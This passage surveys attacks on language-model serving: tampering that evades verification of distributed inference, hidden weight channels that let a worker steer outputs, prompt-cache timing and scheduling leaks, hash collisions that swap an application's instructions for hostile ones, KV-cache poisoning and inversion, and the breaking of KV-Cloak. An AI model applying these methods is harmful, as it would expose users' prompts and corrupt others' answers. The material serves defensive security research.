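A change within the permitted error grows as it passes through the honest workers' layers. Suppose a network tolerates differences of up to 1%. Worker 1 alters its output by 0.5%, and after Worker 2's layers the difference from the unaltered run has grown to 3%. A search for the first output outside the tolerance would identify Worker 2, which did its job correctly. If the network confiscates deposits, it would take Worker 2's instead of Worker 1's.

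SENTINEL's rejections are weak evidence of an attack. It rejected 95.56% of the attacked Qwen runs, but also 87.78% of the honest ones, and on Gemma it rejected honest runs slightly more often than attacked ones. It identified the responsible worker in 5.56% of attacked Gemma runs, the same rate as when the worker added random noise instead.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to SENTINEL. Shi and colleagues had to adapt it to prompts of different lengths, and they froze its averages and thresholds during the test. Dolatabadi and colleagues also assume that honest workers run the first and last layers, but in this test the first worker was malicious.

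In training, SENTINEL did well against crude tampering. When malicious workers sent only zeros as activations, it banned all of them after an average of 6.5 steps and never banned an honest worker. Some subtler attacks got through, but Dolatabadi and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that undetected tampering can move the trained model only a limited distance from where it would otherwise settle, and that this limit is proportional to the detection threshold. The argument doesn't apply to inference, where a single altered pass can ruin the answer and no later steps correct it.

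### The cases TAO caught and missed

TAO identified the attacker every time on Gemma when the first worker was malicious. Shi and colleagues traced this to how rounding errors are distributed in that model. In honest runs, two positions in Gemma's activation vectors accounted for 79.2% of the squared error, compared with 31.9% in Qwen and 2.0% in Muse Glimmer. The attacker limited the total size of the change but not its location, and so altered positions where honest machines almost always agree. TAO detected this because it checks how errors are distributed as well as how large they are.

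On Gemma, TAO also rejected about half of the runs with random noise of the same size, even though the noise hardly affected the answers. An attacker who expected such a check could try to imitate the usual pattern of errors. Shi and colleagues didn't test this, so TAO's success on Gemma may not hold against such an attacker.

TAO's success on Gemma also depended on which worker was malicious. It identified the attacker in 46.67% of runs when the second worker was malicious, 30% when the third was and 80% when the fourth was. On Qwen and Muse Glimmer, it never identified the attacker, whichever worker was malicious.

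The results are especially bad when the attacker is the last worker. No honest worker comes after it, so the check examines its output first. If the check doesn't name the attacker there, it must have accepted the run. TAO therefore accepted every such run on Qwen and Muse Glimmer, and TopLoc accepted every one on all three models, although none of the models solved any problems.

*TensorCommitments* (2026) describes a related weakness. An attacker can sharply alter the generated text by changing only smaller numbers in the last layer's output and leaving the largest ones unchanged. A fingerprint made only from the largest numbers, as TopLoc's is, might not change.

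Yao and colleagues' own attempts to cheat TAO all failed under its measured limits, but they used 32-bit arithmetic. Shi and colleagues used BF16, a 16-bit format whose coarser rounding lets an attacker make larger changes within the permitted error. They also wrote their own version of TAO's tests and replaced its dispute procedure with the comparison at the attacker's known position. Their results show that TAO's numerical tests can miss the attack, but not how the whole system would perform.

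### Checking each worker against the input it received

To protect honest workers from blame, Shi and colleagues suggest that a verifier start from the activations a worker received rather than those from a clean run. In the earlier example, the verifier would feed Worker 1's altered output into its own copy of Worker 2's layers. The result would match Worker 2's output except for rounding, so the verifier would clear Worker 2. TAO and VeriLLM already work this way in their original designs, so many of the failed attributions in the table would probably end with no worker blamed.

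SENTINEL guards against the same problem differently. When a verifier flags a worker, the verifier signals those further down the chain to treat later anomalies in that batch as consequences of the first. This protects honest workers only if a verifier flags the attacker, and Hush-Up's changes are usually too small to be flagged.

Checking each worker's output against the input it actually received doesn't catch the attacker either. Worker 1 received a correct input and returned an output within the tolerance, so it passes, as do Worker 2 and every later worker. A network that relies only on these individual checks will certify the run even though the client receives an empty answer. The method also requires someone to keep the full activations, which exposes the prompt to one more party.

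Errors small enough to be accepted at every layer can still lead to an unacceptable answer. *A Note on Non-Composability of Layerwise Approximate Verification for Neural Inference* (Zamir, 2026) considers a check that recomputes each layer from the input that layer actually received and allows an error of up to δ in each number. The paper proves that for any network built from simple ReLU layers, one can construct another that computes exactly the same function but lets a cheating worker steer the output to any value within a given range without failing the check.

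The second network has a few extra channels that carry zeros whenever everyone is honest. Each layer after the first multiplies these channels by a factor g, and the last layer multiplies them by M and adds them to the output. For a network with k layers and outputs between −R and R, Zamir sets

M = 2R / (δ · gᵏ⁻²).

With R = 20, δ = 0.001, g = 2 and k = 20, M is about 0.15, which is an ordinary size for a weight. A cheating worker puts 0.001 into one of the extra channels at the first layer. Eighteen doublings turn this into about 262, and multiplying by M gives 40, enough to move an output from one end of its range to the other. Every later layer is computed correctly, so the only error is the original 0.001, which the check permits.

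Zamir argues that a dishonest developer could build such channels into a model on purpose, and the model would still pass any audit that only examined its answers. The theorem doesn't show that ordinary models have these channels. The attack is a reasonable worry when the same party supplies the model and runs it, but a volunteer in an open network usually serves a model that someone else made. For this case, Hush-Up shows in practice that small changes can push three ordinary models towards one particular outcome, but it doesn't show that they can produce whatever answer the attacker wants.

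An attacker might prefer a wrong answer to an empty one. Su, Zhang and colleagues presented an attack called ActivationBackdoor at the data-mining conference KDD in 2026. It steers the output by altering activations only under certain conditions, so spot checks could easily miss it if they fell on requests where the attacker had changed nothing. According to Shi and colleagues, ActivationBackdoor doesn't try to keep its changes small, and it was tested against a detector of unusual activations, not against execution checks. It might therefore fail a check that Hush-Up passes. It is not yet known whether an attacker can plant a chosen wrong answer with changes as small as Hush-Up's.

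### Other ways to find the attacker

A network with enough matching machines could pair each worker with a verifier of the same type and tighten the tolerance. An attacker could then make only much smaller changes to the activations without being detected.

The verifier could also keep records over many requests. An honest worker reaches the attacker's chosen level of deviation on about one prompt in ten. Reaching it ten times in a row would be strong evidence of tampering, unless the worker's hardware rounds differently from the verifier's. An attacker could avoid this pattern by interfering only occasionally, but would then spoil fewer answers.

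The client can also help, because it will almost certainly notice an empty answer. In a network like Petals, where several servers may hold the same layers, it could repeat the request, replacing one worker at a time. If the answer came back whenever a particular worker was left out, that worker would be the obvious suspect, even if it had passed the numerical checks. Shi and colleagues' experiments don't cover this approach. It would take a few extra runs for each failure and would be much less useful against an attacker who returned plausible wrong answers.

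## A cache shared between users

If a language-model service shares a prefix cache between customers, a customer who controls none of its machines and sees none of its internal traffic may still be able to find out what others have asked. This is because the server answers sooner when a request begins with text it has already processed. Some caches also let a customer change the answers that others get.

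### The timing leak

In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) measured how much time a prefix cache match saves for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on one A100 GPU. For requests sharing a 2,119-token opening, the first token of the answer took 149.6 ms without the opening in the cache and 32.8 ms with it.

An attacker can therefore send a guess and time the reply. If the reply comes back quickly, someone has recently sent a request with the same opening. *Mirage* (2026) describes the usual probe as a known text P, followed by a guess c and, if needed, filler. If the reply is fast, the attacker adds c to P and guesses the next piece.

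The timing difference between a cache miss and a cache hit isn't always large enough to detect. With a shared opening of 1,447 tokens, Addagada measured 104.1 ms for a miss and 38.7 ms for a hit, using server counters that exclude network delays. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) reports that the difference disappears on a busy server, where requests spend more time in the queue than the cache can save.

### PromptPeek and the order of replies

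Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present an attack called PromptPeek in *I Know What You Asked*. It uses the order in which replies come back, so it doesn't need precise timing. They tested it on SGLang, an open-source serving program, running Llama 2 13B on one A100. When requests are waiting, SGLang's default scheduler first serves those that share the longest opening with text in the cache. One extra matching token is enough to move a request ahead.

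Suppose the victim has sent "Imagine you are an IT expert" and the attacker has already worked out "Imagine you are". The attacker uses a language model on his own computer to find likely next words, such as "an", "a" and "the", and a very unlikely one, such as "%". He sends a batch of identical dummy requests reading "Imagine you are %", then one request for each likely word, then more dummies.

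The first dummies put "Imagine you are %" into the cache and keep the server busy, so later requests have to queue. The later dummies then match four words of cached text. "Imagine you are an" also matches four words, because the victim's prompt is in the cache, but "Imagine you are a" matches only three. The server therefore answers the correct guess before the last dummies and the wrong guesses after them. If every guess comes back after the last dummies, the attacker tries the next words on his list.

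Wu and colleagues report success rates of 99% when the attacker knows the template and wants the user's input, 98% when he knows the input and wants the template, and 95% when he knows neither. These figures count partly recovered prompts as successes. With no prior knowledge, the attacker completely recovered 1,075 of 1,333 prompts, or 81%. When he knew the template, he recovered the complete input in 1,318 cases, or 99%.

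The attack also needs far fewer guesses when the attacker has background knowledge. The token "Frank", from a question about the Frankish Kingdom, took 4,093 guesses without it and 24 with it. For a template that calculates body mass index, the attacker needed 60 guesses to learn that the user was male, 35 years old, 90 kg and 5 feet 9 inches tall.

These counts leave out the dummies. The server handled up to 16 requests at once, and the method needs more than 16 dummies before the guesses and more than 16 after them. Since this test sent one guess at a time, each guess came with at least 34 dummies, and the 60 guesses would have required more than 2,000 requests. A provider that watches for repetitive traffic could probably notice this.

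The cost test also had only one victim sending prompts. In a separate test with many simulated users, the attacker recovered shorter and shorter pieces of the victim's text as the number of users rose above 200, because their requests pushed that text out of memory. Together, 200 users sent less than one request per second. A cache that uses less memory per token gives the attacker more time before this happens. On Llama 3 8B, which has such a cache, the attacker recovered all 153 prompts in full.

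Wu and colleagues didn't try the attack on a public cloud, where a guess may reach a different GPU from the one holding the victim's text.

### An audit of commercial services

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 commercial providers for the leak in September and October 2024. They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from a "victim" account. From an "attacker" account, they then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending, and timed the reply. They compared 250 of these times with 250 times for entirely new prompts, and reported caching only if a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 100 million tests.

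"Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs" reports caching at eight providers. At seven of them (Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate), at least one model shared its cache between unrelated customers. OpenAI did this with an embedding model, which turns text into vectors for searching, but its chat model GPT-4o mini shared a cache only within a customer's organisation. Anthropic, the eighth provider, also shared its cache only within an organisation, as its documentation stated.

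Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the paper came out.

The audit shows that a customer could check whether someone had sent a particular long text. Gu and colleagues also tried to extract unknown prompts token by token, but failed because they couldn't reliably detect one additional cached token, and a single mistake makes all later guesses useless. Repeating the measurement doesn't help much, because the attacker's first probe caches the guess and the second probe matches it. For the same reasons, they doubted that the earlier attack in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) threatened real services. That attack ran without network delays,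 cleared the cache between measurements and took over 200 measurements per token.

Developers can end up sharing a cache even when the provider separates its customers properly. Many developers reach models through a gateway, a company that forwards requests to several providers. If the gateway sends everyone's requests under its own account, the provider treats all those developers as one customer. *CacheProbe* (2026) audited this arrangement and, according to *KeyPooling* (2026), found cache reuse between customers of the gateway OpenRouter when they used OpenRouter's own capacity. *KeyPooling* traced the problem through several gateways and found that when one gateway forwards requests to another, the second can overwrite the label that the first uses to keep customers apart.

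### Whether 16-token blocks stop the guessing

Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow in the Cache*, argue that modern memory management makes these attacks impractical. Their own work concerns an attacker who obtains a copy of the cache. By default, vLLM reuses text only in whole blocks of 16 tokens. It gives each block a key computed from the block's tokens and the previous block's key:

hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, tokens of block j).

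H is a hash function. If one token in a block is wrong, the key is different and the server recomputes the whole block. The attacker can't tell that the other 15 tokens were right, so he can't guess the block one token at a time.

Matching cached text in blocks of 16 tokens defeats blind search, because Qwen's vocabulary of about 152,000 entries allows 152,000¹⁶, or about 10⁸³, possible blocks. It doesn't affect PromptPeek on SGLang, because SGLang matches text token by token.

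Addagada points out that the attacker often knows most of the block. Suppose a bank's assistant fills in the template "Show transactions for account <n> in <month>". Anyone who uses the assistant may be able to learn the wording, which leaves only the account number and the month to guess. An eight-digit account number has 10⁸ possibilities, or 10⁴ to 10⁶ if the attacker knows the digits that identify the branch. Whatever the block size, the attacker needs only one request to check whether a particular customer has asked about his account in a given month.

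This count leaves out some practical limits. In Addagada's measurements, the cache saved 116.8 ms over 2,119 tokens, or about 0.9 ms per block. If the account number comes at the end of a long prompt, a correct guess is only about a millisecond faster than a wrong one, and ordinary network delays would hide the difference. If it comes near the beginning and a long standard text follows, a correct guess lets the server reuse that text as well, and the difference can exceed 100 ms. The attacker also has to know every other token in the block, and if the prompt ends before the block is full, the server has no complete block to reuse.

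Long lists of guesses are impractical too. At 1,000 requests per second, an attacker can try 10,000 guesses in ten seconds, but trying 10⁸ account numbers takes 28 hours. Every wrong guess also adds its own text to the cache, which would push the victim's text out long before the attacker finished.

Larger blocks thus protect free text well but short, predictable fields badly. Results from *InputSnatch* (2024), an attack on template-based prompts, fit this pattern. Addagada reports that it recovered the name of a disease in 62% of cases but a description of symptoms in only 13.5%. Gu and colleagues had also expected known templates to be easier to attack. Addagada's own attack success rates add little evidence, because they come from a simulation that assumes that the undefended cache leaks.

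### Colliding cache keys

The same hash keys can let an attacker alter answers. A server that looks up blocks by hash key treats any two blocks with the same key as the same text. If an attacker finds a different text with the same hash key, called a collision, the server uses one text's stored attention keys and values while processing the other.

In *Cache Me, Catch You* (NDSS security conference, 2026), Wu, Ying and colleagues built six attacks that exploit mistaken cache matches. Three use colliding text keys, one uses colliding image keys, and two target semantic caches, which store finished answers and return them for questions of similar meaning.

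| Attack | What the attacker does | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| System-prompt collision | caches hostile instructions under the key of an application's standing instructions | the application's users get answers based on the hostile instructions |
| Prompt collision | caches a text under the key of a prompt that a user will send | the user gets the attacker's answer |
| Block collision | sends a harmful block with the same key as a harmless cached one | a model that screens the text processes the harmless block instead |
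| Image collision | sends a harmful image with the same key as a harmless one | a model that reviews images judges the harmless one |
| Semantic poisoning | asks a malicious question close in meaning to a common one | people who ask the common question get the stored malicious answer |
| Semantic poisoning through retrieval | uses an application's document search to build such questions | the same, in applications that look up documents |

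To replace an application's instructions, the attacker has to get his text into the cache while the genuine text isn't there. If the genuine text is already cached, his request matches that entry and reads it without changing it.

Finding collisions was easy because many serving programs used hash functions designed for speed. vLLM and LMDeploy used Python's built-in hash function, AIBrix and Hugging Face's TGI used xxHash, and Alibaba's rtp-llm used the Jenkins hash. Wu, Ying and colleagues list all five as vulnerable to text collisions. SGLang was safe from text collisions because it compares the tokens themselves, but its image cache was vulnerable.

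The attack on vLLM took about 30 minutes on two processor cores to find collisions that matched the cache every time and changed the model's later output. GPTCache, a semantic cache, returned the attacker's poisoned answer in 75% of cases. Each successful attack cost much less than a dollar.

The image attack worked even though vLLM used a strong hash function for images, because vLLM hashed only the list of pixel values and left out the image's width and height. A picture 100 pixels wide and 200 high can have the same list as one 200 wide and 100 high, even though the two look different, and any hash function would then produce the same hash for both.

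vLLM, AIBrix and GPTCache adopted the researchers' fixes. The developers of SGLang, LMDeploy and rtp-llm acknowledged the problems.

Short keys cause collisions even without a clever search. LMCache, a program that stores KV caches for servers such as vLLM, shortened the keys of images and other media to 16 bits, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-10813* (2026). Sixteen bits allow only 65,536 different keys. If the keys are evenly spread, the chance that at least two of n images share one is about

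1 − exp(−n² / 131,072).

The chance that at least two images share a key passes 50% at about 300 images. An attacker who wants to match one particular image needs about 45,000 attempts for a 50% chance of success. With 256-bit keys, the attacker would need about 10⁷⁷ attempts.

The flaw affects versions up to 0.4.6. GitLab rates it as low severity, 3.6 out of 10, because the attacker needs local access to the machine and the attack is hard to carry out. On 9 August 2026, GitLab listed no fix, and the developers had not yet accepted a proposed one.

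### Text reused at a new position

Prefix caching saves nothing when two prompts contain the same document after different openings. Some newer systems, including LMCache, therefore reuse the keys and values of a passage wherever it appears. *HIJACKKV* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can exploit this reuse without finding a collision.

From the second layer on, the keys and values of a passage also carry information from the text before it. This is harmless with ordinary prefix caching, because the server reuses them only if everything before the passage is also the same. If the server can reuse them at any position, they carry information from the old context into the new prompt.

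In the HijackKV attack, an ordinary user takes a text that others are likely to need, such as a company's list of frequently asked questions (FAQ), and puts an optimised opening in front of it. The server processes the whole request and caches the FAQ's keys and values, which the opening has influenced. When another employee asks a question that includes the FAQ, the server finds the matching text and reuses the cached keys and values. The employee's prompt contains nothing hostile, so a filter that checks it for malicious instructions will find none.

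The attacker must know that the service shares this kind of cache, but he doesn't need access to the cache itself. He optimises the opening on a copy of the model, or on a substitute if he can't obtain the same model.

HijackKV succeeded on the first attempt in 94% of cases on average. It still worked when only 10% of the passages were found in the cache, and after more than 1,000 tokens of unrelated text. Systems of this type usually recompute 10% to 20% of a reused passage to keep answers accurate, but the attack remained effective even when they recomputed half.

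### What the defences cost

The simplest defence against both leaks and altered answers is a separate cache for each user. An attacker can then match or poison only his own entries. Gu and colleagues consider per-user caching the only form of prompt caching that leaks nothing between users. They expect it to keep most of the speed gained from caching, since different users rarely send the same long text.

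The effect of giving each user a separate cache depends on the application. For a company chatbot whose standing instructions take up 655 MB of cache, separate copies for 1,000 users would take 655 GB. If the server can't keep them all, it has to repeat the prefill. In Addagada's test, losing a cache match about as long as these instructions delayed the first token by 117 ms.

A server can separate users without running separate caches by adding a secret salt to the hash, meaning a value that differs for each user:

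h₀ = H(salt, tokens of the first block).

Each later key depends on the one before it, so the salt changes every key in the prompt. The same text sent by two users has different keys, so neither user's request can match the other's cache entries. vLLM offers this as an option. Computing the salt took 1.3 microseconds per request in Addagada's test, but users lose the benefit of sharing. A gateway that forwards all its customers' requests under one identity would give them all the same salt.

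Addagada proposes adding the salt only where the private part of the prompt begins, so that users can still share the preamble of standing instructions. This would keep an estimated 93% of the time saved by full sharing with a 2,000-token preamble and 119 private tokens, and 63% with a 1,500-token preamble. vLLM would need an extra setting to support the method. The preamble would also remain open to probing, which matters if the company considers its instructions confidential.

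Salts don't help with semantic caches, which look for similar meanings rather than equal keys. These need a separate index for each user.

| Defence | What it prevents | Speed given up |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cache or secret salt per user | timing leaks, and poisoned entries reaching other users | all reuse between users; about 117 ms for a shared opening of 2,119 tokens |
| Salt from the private part onwards | guesses about the private part | an estimated 7% of the saving with a 2,000-token preamble, 37% with 1,500 |
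| Delaying every fast reply | timing leaks | users lose the whole gain in response time; the provider still saves GPU work |
| Strong hash function | practical text collisions | about 0.3 microseconds per key |
| Hashing image size and colour data as well | image collisions of the kind shown | a few more bytes to hash |
| Recomputing half of a reused passage | not enough to stop HijackKV | roughly half the saving |
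| Reusing text only after an identical opening | HijackKV | all reuse at new positions |

A strong hash is fast enough to use everywhere. A 10,000-token prompt has 625 blocks, and computing their keys at 0.3 microseconds each takes about 0.2 ms. Separating users' caches is harder to justify for an operator whose customers all share a long preamble, and researchers are still trying to reduce the loss of throughput. *Isonomy* (2026), for example, claims to isolate every request at nearly the throughput of full sharing.

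Wu and colleagues suggest that SGLang's queue move a request ahead only if it matches at least two additional tokens. The attacker then has to guess several tokens together, while the server keeps most of the benefit of its scheduling. As with vLLM's blocks, this would give less protection to fields with few possible values.

### Bugs that mix up users' data

These defences all assume that the server tracks which cache entry belongs to which request. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) describes GRIEF, a tool that tests this assumption by sending many overlapping requests, monitoring the server's responses, and varying the combinations that look promising. In one failure the paper describes, a request reuses out-of-date cache entries from another request, which contaminates the answer.

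By July 2026, GRIEF had found 16 vulnerabilities in vLLM and SGLang, according to a report by Brachfeld (2026) for the University of Maryland, where most of the researchers work. Developers had confirmed ten, and four had received CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for security flaws. Some of the flaws exposed one user's private prompt in another user's session, while others corrupted the answers to unrelated requests or froze the server.

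A salt doesn't help if the server reads the wrong block of memory after it has checked the key. Such faults are easy to overlook because they appear only when valid requests overlap, and users who receive someone else's text tend to assume the model is hallucinating.

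## A KV cache stored or sent unencrypted

Anyone who obtains a copy of an unencrypted cache, whether the company running the service, an administrator of its storage, or an intruder, can work out the prompt directly, while a customer who probes a shared cache can only infer its contents from response times. In *Shadow in the Cache*, Luo and colleagues reconstructed prompts almost perfectly from plaintext caches when they had the model's weights. They also designed KV-Cloak, a fast way of disguising caches, which other researchers broke in November 2026.

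### Why caches leave the GPU

The cache of a 10,000-token conversation with the example model takes up 3.3 GB, so a hundred of them take up about 330 GB, which exceeds the total memory of four 80 GB GPUs. Serving programs therefore move the caches of idle conversations out of GPU memory. *Encrypting KV cache at rest using LMCache* (Cao, 2026) describes three levels of storage in LMCache: the GPU's memory, the server's main memory, and a shared store such as a file system or an online storage bucket. Many customers' caches end up in the same store, so one misconfigured access rule or one leaked snapshot can expose them all. In disaggregated serving, the whole cache also crosses the network.

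According to Luo and colleagues, services usually encrypt the user's connection but almost always store and send the cache as plaintext, because encrypting gigabytes of data would add delay. Even services that process prompts inside a TEE may deliberately keep the cache outside it. Older TEEs had too little memory for large caches, but *OTRO* (2026) notes that newer ones can protect a whole virtual machine with several terabytes. *Here is a GIFT* (2026) describes a system that moves overflowing caches to protected main memory. That protection does not cover a shared store on other machines.

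Luo and colleagues assume that the attacker has the cache and the weights of the model, or at least those of its public base model, but can't see the activations while the GPU is computing.

### Recovering the prompt by algebra

Each layer computes a token's value vector v by multiplying the layer's input x by a table of weights W. If W has an inverse, the attacker can reverse the calculation:

v = xW, so x = vW⁻¹.

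In the first layer, the input x comes directly from the token's embedding, so the attacker can look up which token it belongs to. The same method works on keys once the attacker undoes the rotation that marks each token's position.

This inversion attack recovered prompts perfectly from the first layer of Llama-7B, where the weight matrix W is square. In deeper layers, the attack produced nonsense because the input x mixes information from several tokens and matches no entry in the embedding table.

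Newer models usually store shorter keys and values, which means W has no inverse. In the example model, each layer turns 8,192 numbers into 1,024, so countless inputs give the same result. The attack failed on three of the four newer models whose exact weights the attacker had. Shorter vectors still give the first layer little protection, because the attacker only has to consider inputs that correspond to tokens. He can compute the first-layer value vector of every token in the vocabulary and pick the token whose vector is closest to the stolen one.

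### Matching candidate tokens

The collision attack extends this matching to every layer. The attacker recovers the prompt from left to right, as Qu and colleagues did with activations.

Suppose an attacker has recovered "The patient has", that only four words could come next, and that each key has three numbers. The next stolen key is (1.2, −0.7, 0.5). The attacker adds each candidate word to the recovered text, runs the result through their own copy of the model, and measures how far the candidate's key is from the stolen one.

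| Candidate | Key from the attacker's copy | Distance from the stolen key |
|---|---|---|
| flu | (0.3, 0.4, −0.1) | 1.54 |
| asthma | (1.2, −0.7, 0.4) | 0.10 |
| diabetes | (−0.5, 0.1, 0.9) | 1.92 |
| cancer | (0.6, −1.5, 1.1) | 1.17 |

"Asthma" is by far the closest, and rounding on different hardware could explain the small remaining distance. He adds the word to the recovered text and moves on to the next key.

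With a real vocabulary, Luo and colleagues try the most likely tokens first, as Thomas and colleagues did. They process candidates in batches of 256 and accept the first one whose distance is more than three standard deviations below the batch average. On Llama 3.2 1B, searching only the most likely eighth of the vocabulary cut the average time for one layer from 5.06 to 2.17 seconds and kept 96.1% of the accuracy.

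The weakness of this rule is that a wrong token passes it about 0.13% of the time. If τ is the threshold and the right token is in place r on the list, the attacker succeeds with probability

P(wrong token's distance > τ)^(r−1) × P(right token's distance < τ).

For r = 64, the first factor is about 92%, and one wrong token distorts the comparisons for all later tokens. In a stronger version of the attack, the attacker first sends his own text, measures the distances that correct and incorrect tokens produce, and uses them to set τ.

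The keys or values of a single layer are enough for this attack. In the example model, one layer takes up 41 MB of the 3.3 GB cache, so leaking a small part of the cache can reveal the whole prompt.

### Making the model repeat the prompt

In the injection attack, the attacker loads the stolen cache into his own copy of the model and adds the instruction "Repeat the previous content." The model treats the stolen keys and values as its conversation history and repeats or paraphrases the original prompt. The attacker needs the cache of every layer but only has to generate one answer. Luo and colleagues say the attack also works when the server has dropped less important tokens from the cache to save space, because the general meaning survives.

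They tested all three attacks on 1,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations, using seven models with up to 8 billion weights. The table shows BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and unrelated text scored below 0.1. The ranges cover results from the first, middle and last layers.

| Model that produced the cache | Attacker's weights | Inversion, first layer | Collision | Strengthened collision | Injection |
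|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | same | 1.00 | 0.45–0.77 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | same | 1.00 | 0.79–0.89 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | same | 0.06 | 0.67–0.82 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | same | 0.07 | 0.65–0.87 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | same | 0.23 | 0.55–0.92 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned by DeepSeek | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.08 | 0.49–0.64 | 0.26–0.89 | 0.61 |
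| Llama 2 7B | Llama-7B | 0.07 | 0.06–0.07 | 0.06–0.08 | 0.09 |

Fine-tuning weakened the strengthened collision attack, especially in the middle layer, where the strengthened attack did worse than the plain one. Luo and colleagues had set the threshold for a correct token ranked eighth, but in that layer the correct token probably ranked below 128th. Fine-tuning hardly affected the injection attack.

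All the attacks failed when the attacker used Llama-7B to read caches from Llama 2 7B, a separately trained model of similar design. An operator with a private model therefore has some protection against outsiders who steal only the cache, but none against employees who can also copy the weights. The injection attack's average score of 0.58 excludes the failed attempt with Llama-7B.

### How KV-Cloak disguises a cache

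An earlier defence, KV-Shield, shuffles the numbers in keys and values and keeps the secret order in a TEE. *A First Look At Efficient And Secure On-Device LLM Inference* (2024), which introduced it, reports that shuffling the weights of a model with more than 20 layers could take five minutes in a prototype with 16 MB of protected memory. Luo and colleagues consider KV-Shield insecure because the order never changes and the numbers themselves remain visible. It also doesn't work with the rotations that newer models use to mark positions.

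KV-Cloak protects the cache in blocks of, for example, 16 tokens. Let K be a table of keys with one row per token and one column for each of the 128 numbers in a key. The simplest version multiplies K by two secret invertible matrices:

K′ = SKM.

S blends the rows and M blends the columns. The server recovers the keys with K = S⁻¹K′M⁻¹.

Fixed matrices aren't enough, because an attacker who can send his own prompts knows K for those prompts. He can choose two prompts with slightly different keys and subtract the disguised versions:

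K′₁ − K′₂ = S(K₁ − K₂)M.

If K₁ and K₂ differed in only one number, the result would be one column of S multiplied by one row of M. The attacker can solve for both matrices, apart from a common factor, by combining enough prompts. For blocks of this size, Luo and colleagues' formula gives roughly 300,000 arithmetic operations, which takes a computer almost no time.

KV-Cloak therefore also shuffles the rows with a new random permutation P for every block:

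K′ = SPKM.

Sixteen rows have about 2 × 10¹³ possible orders, and the attacker no longer knows which order applies to his own text.

The model still gives the same answer. The server undoes S before using the cache but can leave the rows shuffled, because attention computes a weighted sum of the values and the order of a sum doesn't matter. Each key already contains its token's position. The server can also leave M in place if it multiplies each query q by the matching inverse:

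(q(M⁻¹)ᵀ)(kM)ᵀ = q(M⁻¹)ᵀMᵀkᵀ = qkᵀ.

The attention scores are therefore unchanged. A second matrix similarly transforms the values, and the next step of the layer reverses the transformation. The provider can build both matrices into the model's weights in advance, which avoids most of the extra computation during inference.

Shuffling has no effect when all 16 rows are the same, which can happen if a prompt repeats one token. KV-Cloak therefore adds a secret mask A to the keys before shuffling. The mask contains unusually large numbers, so the server can find it after undoing S and subtract it without storing P.

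With KV-Cloak, none of the three attacks scored above 0.12, and Llama 3.1 8B kept its accuracy of 66.8% on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Protecting 1 GB of cache took 15.41 ms, or 0.45% of the prefill time, and overheads in the other tests were also mostly under 1%. Differential privacy noise, even at a very weak setting, cut the same model's accuracy to 28.3%, and the strengthened collision attack still recovered nearly everything from the middle and last layers.

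### Breaking KV-Cloak with a repeated token

Luo and colleagues tested KV-Cloak against their own three attacks. *When Shuffling Fails* (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a new attack designed specifically against KV-Cloak. It assumes an attacker who can send requests and read the disguised caches, as the operator of a storage pool could.

He sends a prompt that repeats one token and looks at the first layer's values. All 16 rows in a block are equal, so the shuffle changes only the position of the mask. In KV-Cloak's published code, the mask fills a single row, which leaves 16 possible results instead of 2 × 10¹³. If the mask lands in row j, the result is

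Cⱼ = uwᵀ + sⱼaᵀ.

Here uwᵀ is the disguised text, sⱼ is column j of S, and a is the mask. Subtracting two results cancels the text:

Cᵢ − Cⱼ = (sᵢ − sⱼ)aᵀ.

The attacker works out the mask and S from these differences, then finds M by comparing w with the repeated token's real value vector, which he can compute from the public weights. One known vector is enough because KV-Cloak's M, unlike an arbitrary matrix, only rotates pairs of numbers. For 128 numbers, that leaves 64 unknown angles.

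An attacker needs an average of 16 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/16) ≈ 54 blocks, or about 870 tokens, to see all 16 results. In Yi and colleagues' tests, a 1,024-token prompt was enough in 60 of 100 trials, and a 2,048-token prompt was enough in all 100. The attacker can then remove the disguise from other users' blocks and look up each row in a table of first-layer value vectors.

The attack recovered every token in the complete blocks of 3,000 real chat prompts, on 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. It didn't recover the order of tokens within a block. A language model trying to restore the order put 29% of the tokens in the right position and reconstructed only one of 602 prompts exactly. Sensitive details can still be easy to identify. In a test on 100 invented requests containing passwords, card numbers and similar data, the attacker knew the surrounding text and had 100 candidates for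 the missing value. The correct value ranked first in 95 cases and tied for first in the other five.

The attack works only if the attacker's prompt and the victim's use the same secrets. When Yi and colleagues replaced all the secrets, the old calibration recovered only 0.4% of tokens, but a new calibration restored recovery to 100%. Changing the secrets once a day would therefore only make the attacker recalibrate, which takes little effort. To stop the attack, the secrets would have to change for every request, which is awkward if M is already part of the weights. A mask with 16 different rows would restore the full number of possible results for a repeated token, but Yi and colleagues didn't test whether it would be secure. KV-Cloak's developers acknowledged the vulnerability on 17 November 2026.

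Yi and colleagues also found larger errors in restored caches than the MMLU results suggest. With 16-bit numbers, only 172 of 18,060 short continuations matched the unprotected model's next token and kept the scores within a set limit. With 32-bit numbers, 99% met both conditions, except where a block mixed text with padding.

### Whether ordinary encryption is too slow

Luo and colleagues designed KV-Cloak because they considered ordinary encryption too slow for caches. In their test, AES, the standard cipher, took 3,020.9 ms per gigabyte, or 88% of prefill time. At that speed, AES would take about 10 seconds to process the 3.3 GB cache.

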